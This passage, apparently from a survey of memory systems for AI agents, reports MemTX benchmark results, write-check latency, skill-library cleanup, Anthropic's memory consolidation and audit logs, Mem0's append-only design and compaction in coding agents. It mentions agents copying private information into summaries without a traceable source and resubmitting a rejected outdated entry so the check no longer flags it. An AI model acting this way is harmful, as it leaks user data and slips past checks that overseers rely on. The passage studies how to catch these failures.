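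Depending on the model, MemTX succeeded in 76% to 96% of the 90 cases that the researchers designed around such failures. With four of the five models it beat all eight alternatives, and with GPT-5.5 it roughly tied the best of them. Removing either the conflict check or the linked retractions lowered its success rate by about 11 points. MemTX used at most 14% more tokens than the alternatives and took about as long.

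In a harder set of cases, every system, including MemTX, failed when an agent copied private information into a summary without recording its source, because none could trace the copy. Tracking sources therefore depends on the agent declaring them, and ordinary summarising often drops them. In other cases, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated entry, but the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction and the check no longer flagged it as late.

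Lam and colleagues predict that contradiction checks will slow down writes to memory, but bookkeeping alone need not. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) reports a median of about 17 milliseconds for a complete governed write. In a separate breakdown, checking whether a process may still write and whether every copy is complete took only 0.044 milliseconds. Those checks don't judge whether an entry is true. Asking a language model to judge that takes far longer, so it is better done in the background.

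Some upkeep of skill libraries needs no model calls. *SkillOps* uses fixed rules to merge duplicates, retire skills that keep failing and add missing checks. This cleanup raised success by 0.7 to 2.9 points for agents that search for skills. The rules detect visible defects, so a nine-call workaround that succeeds would again stay in the library.

### What products document

Anthropic's background consolidation jobs, called "dreams", resemble the log and periodic correction in SSGM. According to Anthropic, they merge duplicates and replace contradicted entries with the latest value. The latest value may be wrong, but a developer can review the new store and restore the old one.

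Dreams usually take minutes to tens of minutes, so they run separately from the agent's work. They rewrite the store as a whole. Anthropic warns that instructing a dream to change a particular sentence generally has no effect, and directs developers to edit individual memories, including distorted ones, directly.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that records which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can return to an earlier version. They can also make a shared store read-only, which stops an agent from spreading its own mistakes through the whole organisation. The log helps trace an error, but it is less specific than a label showing whether the user, a tool or the agent made the claim.

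Mem0, by contrast, stopped updating and deleting facts in its 2026 redesign and now only adds them, according to tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Memory Needs a Garbage Collector* (2026). This preserves the history, but old and new facts then exist side by side, so the product depends on retrieval to pick the current one. The article argues that popular benchmarks encourage this choice because they mostly test whether a system remembers what someone said, and seldom whether that information is still true.

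Coding agents have not settled on a method for compaction, which means shortening their own history. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, studied the source code of 13 open-source agents and found seven different compaction strategies, even though the agents had converged on much the same basic tools for reading, searching, editing and running code.
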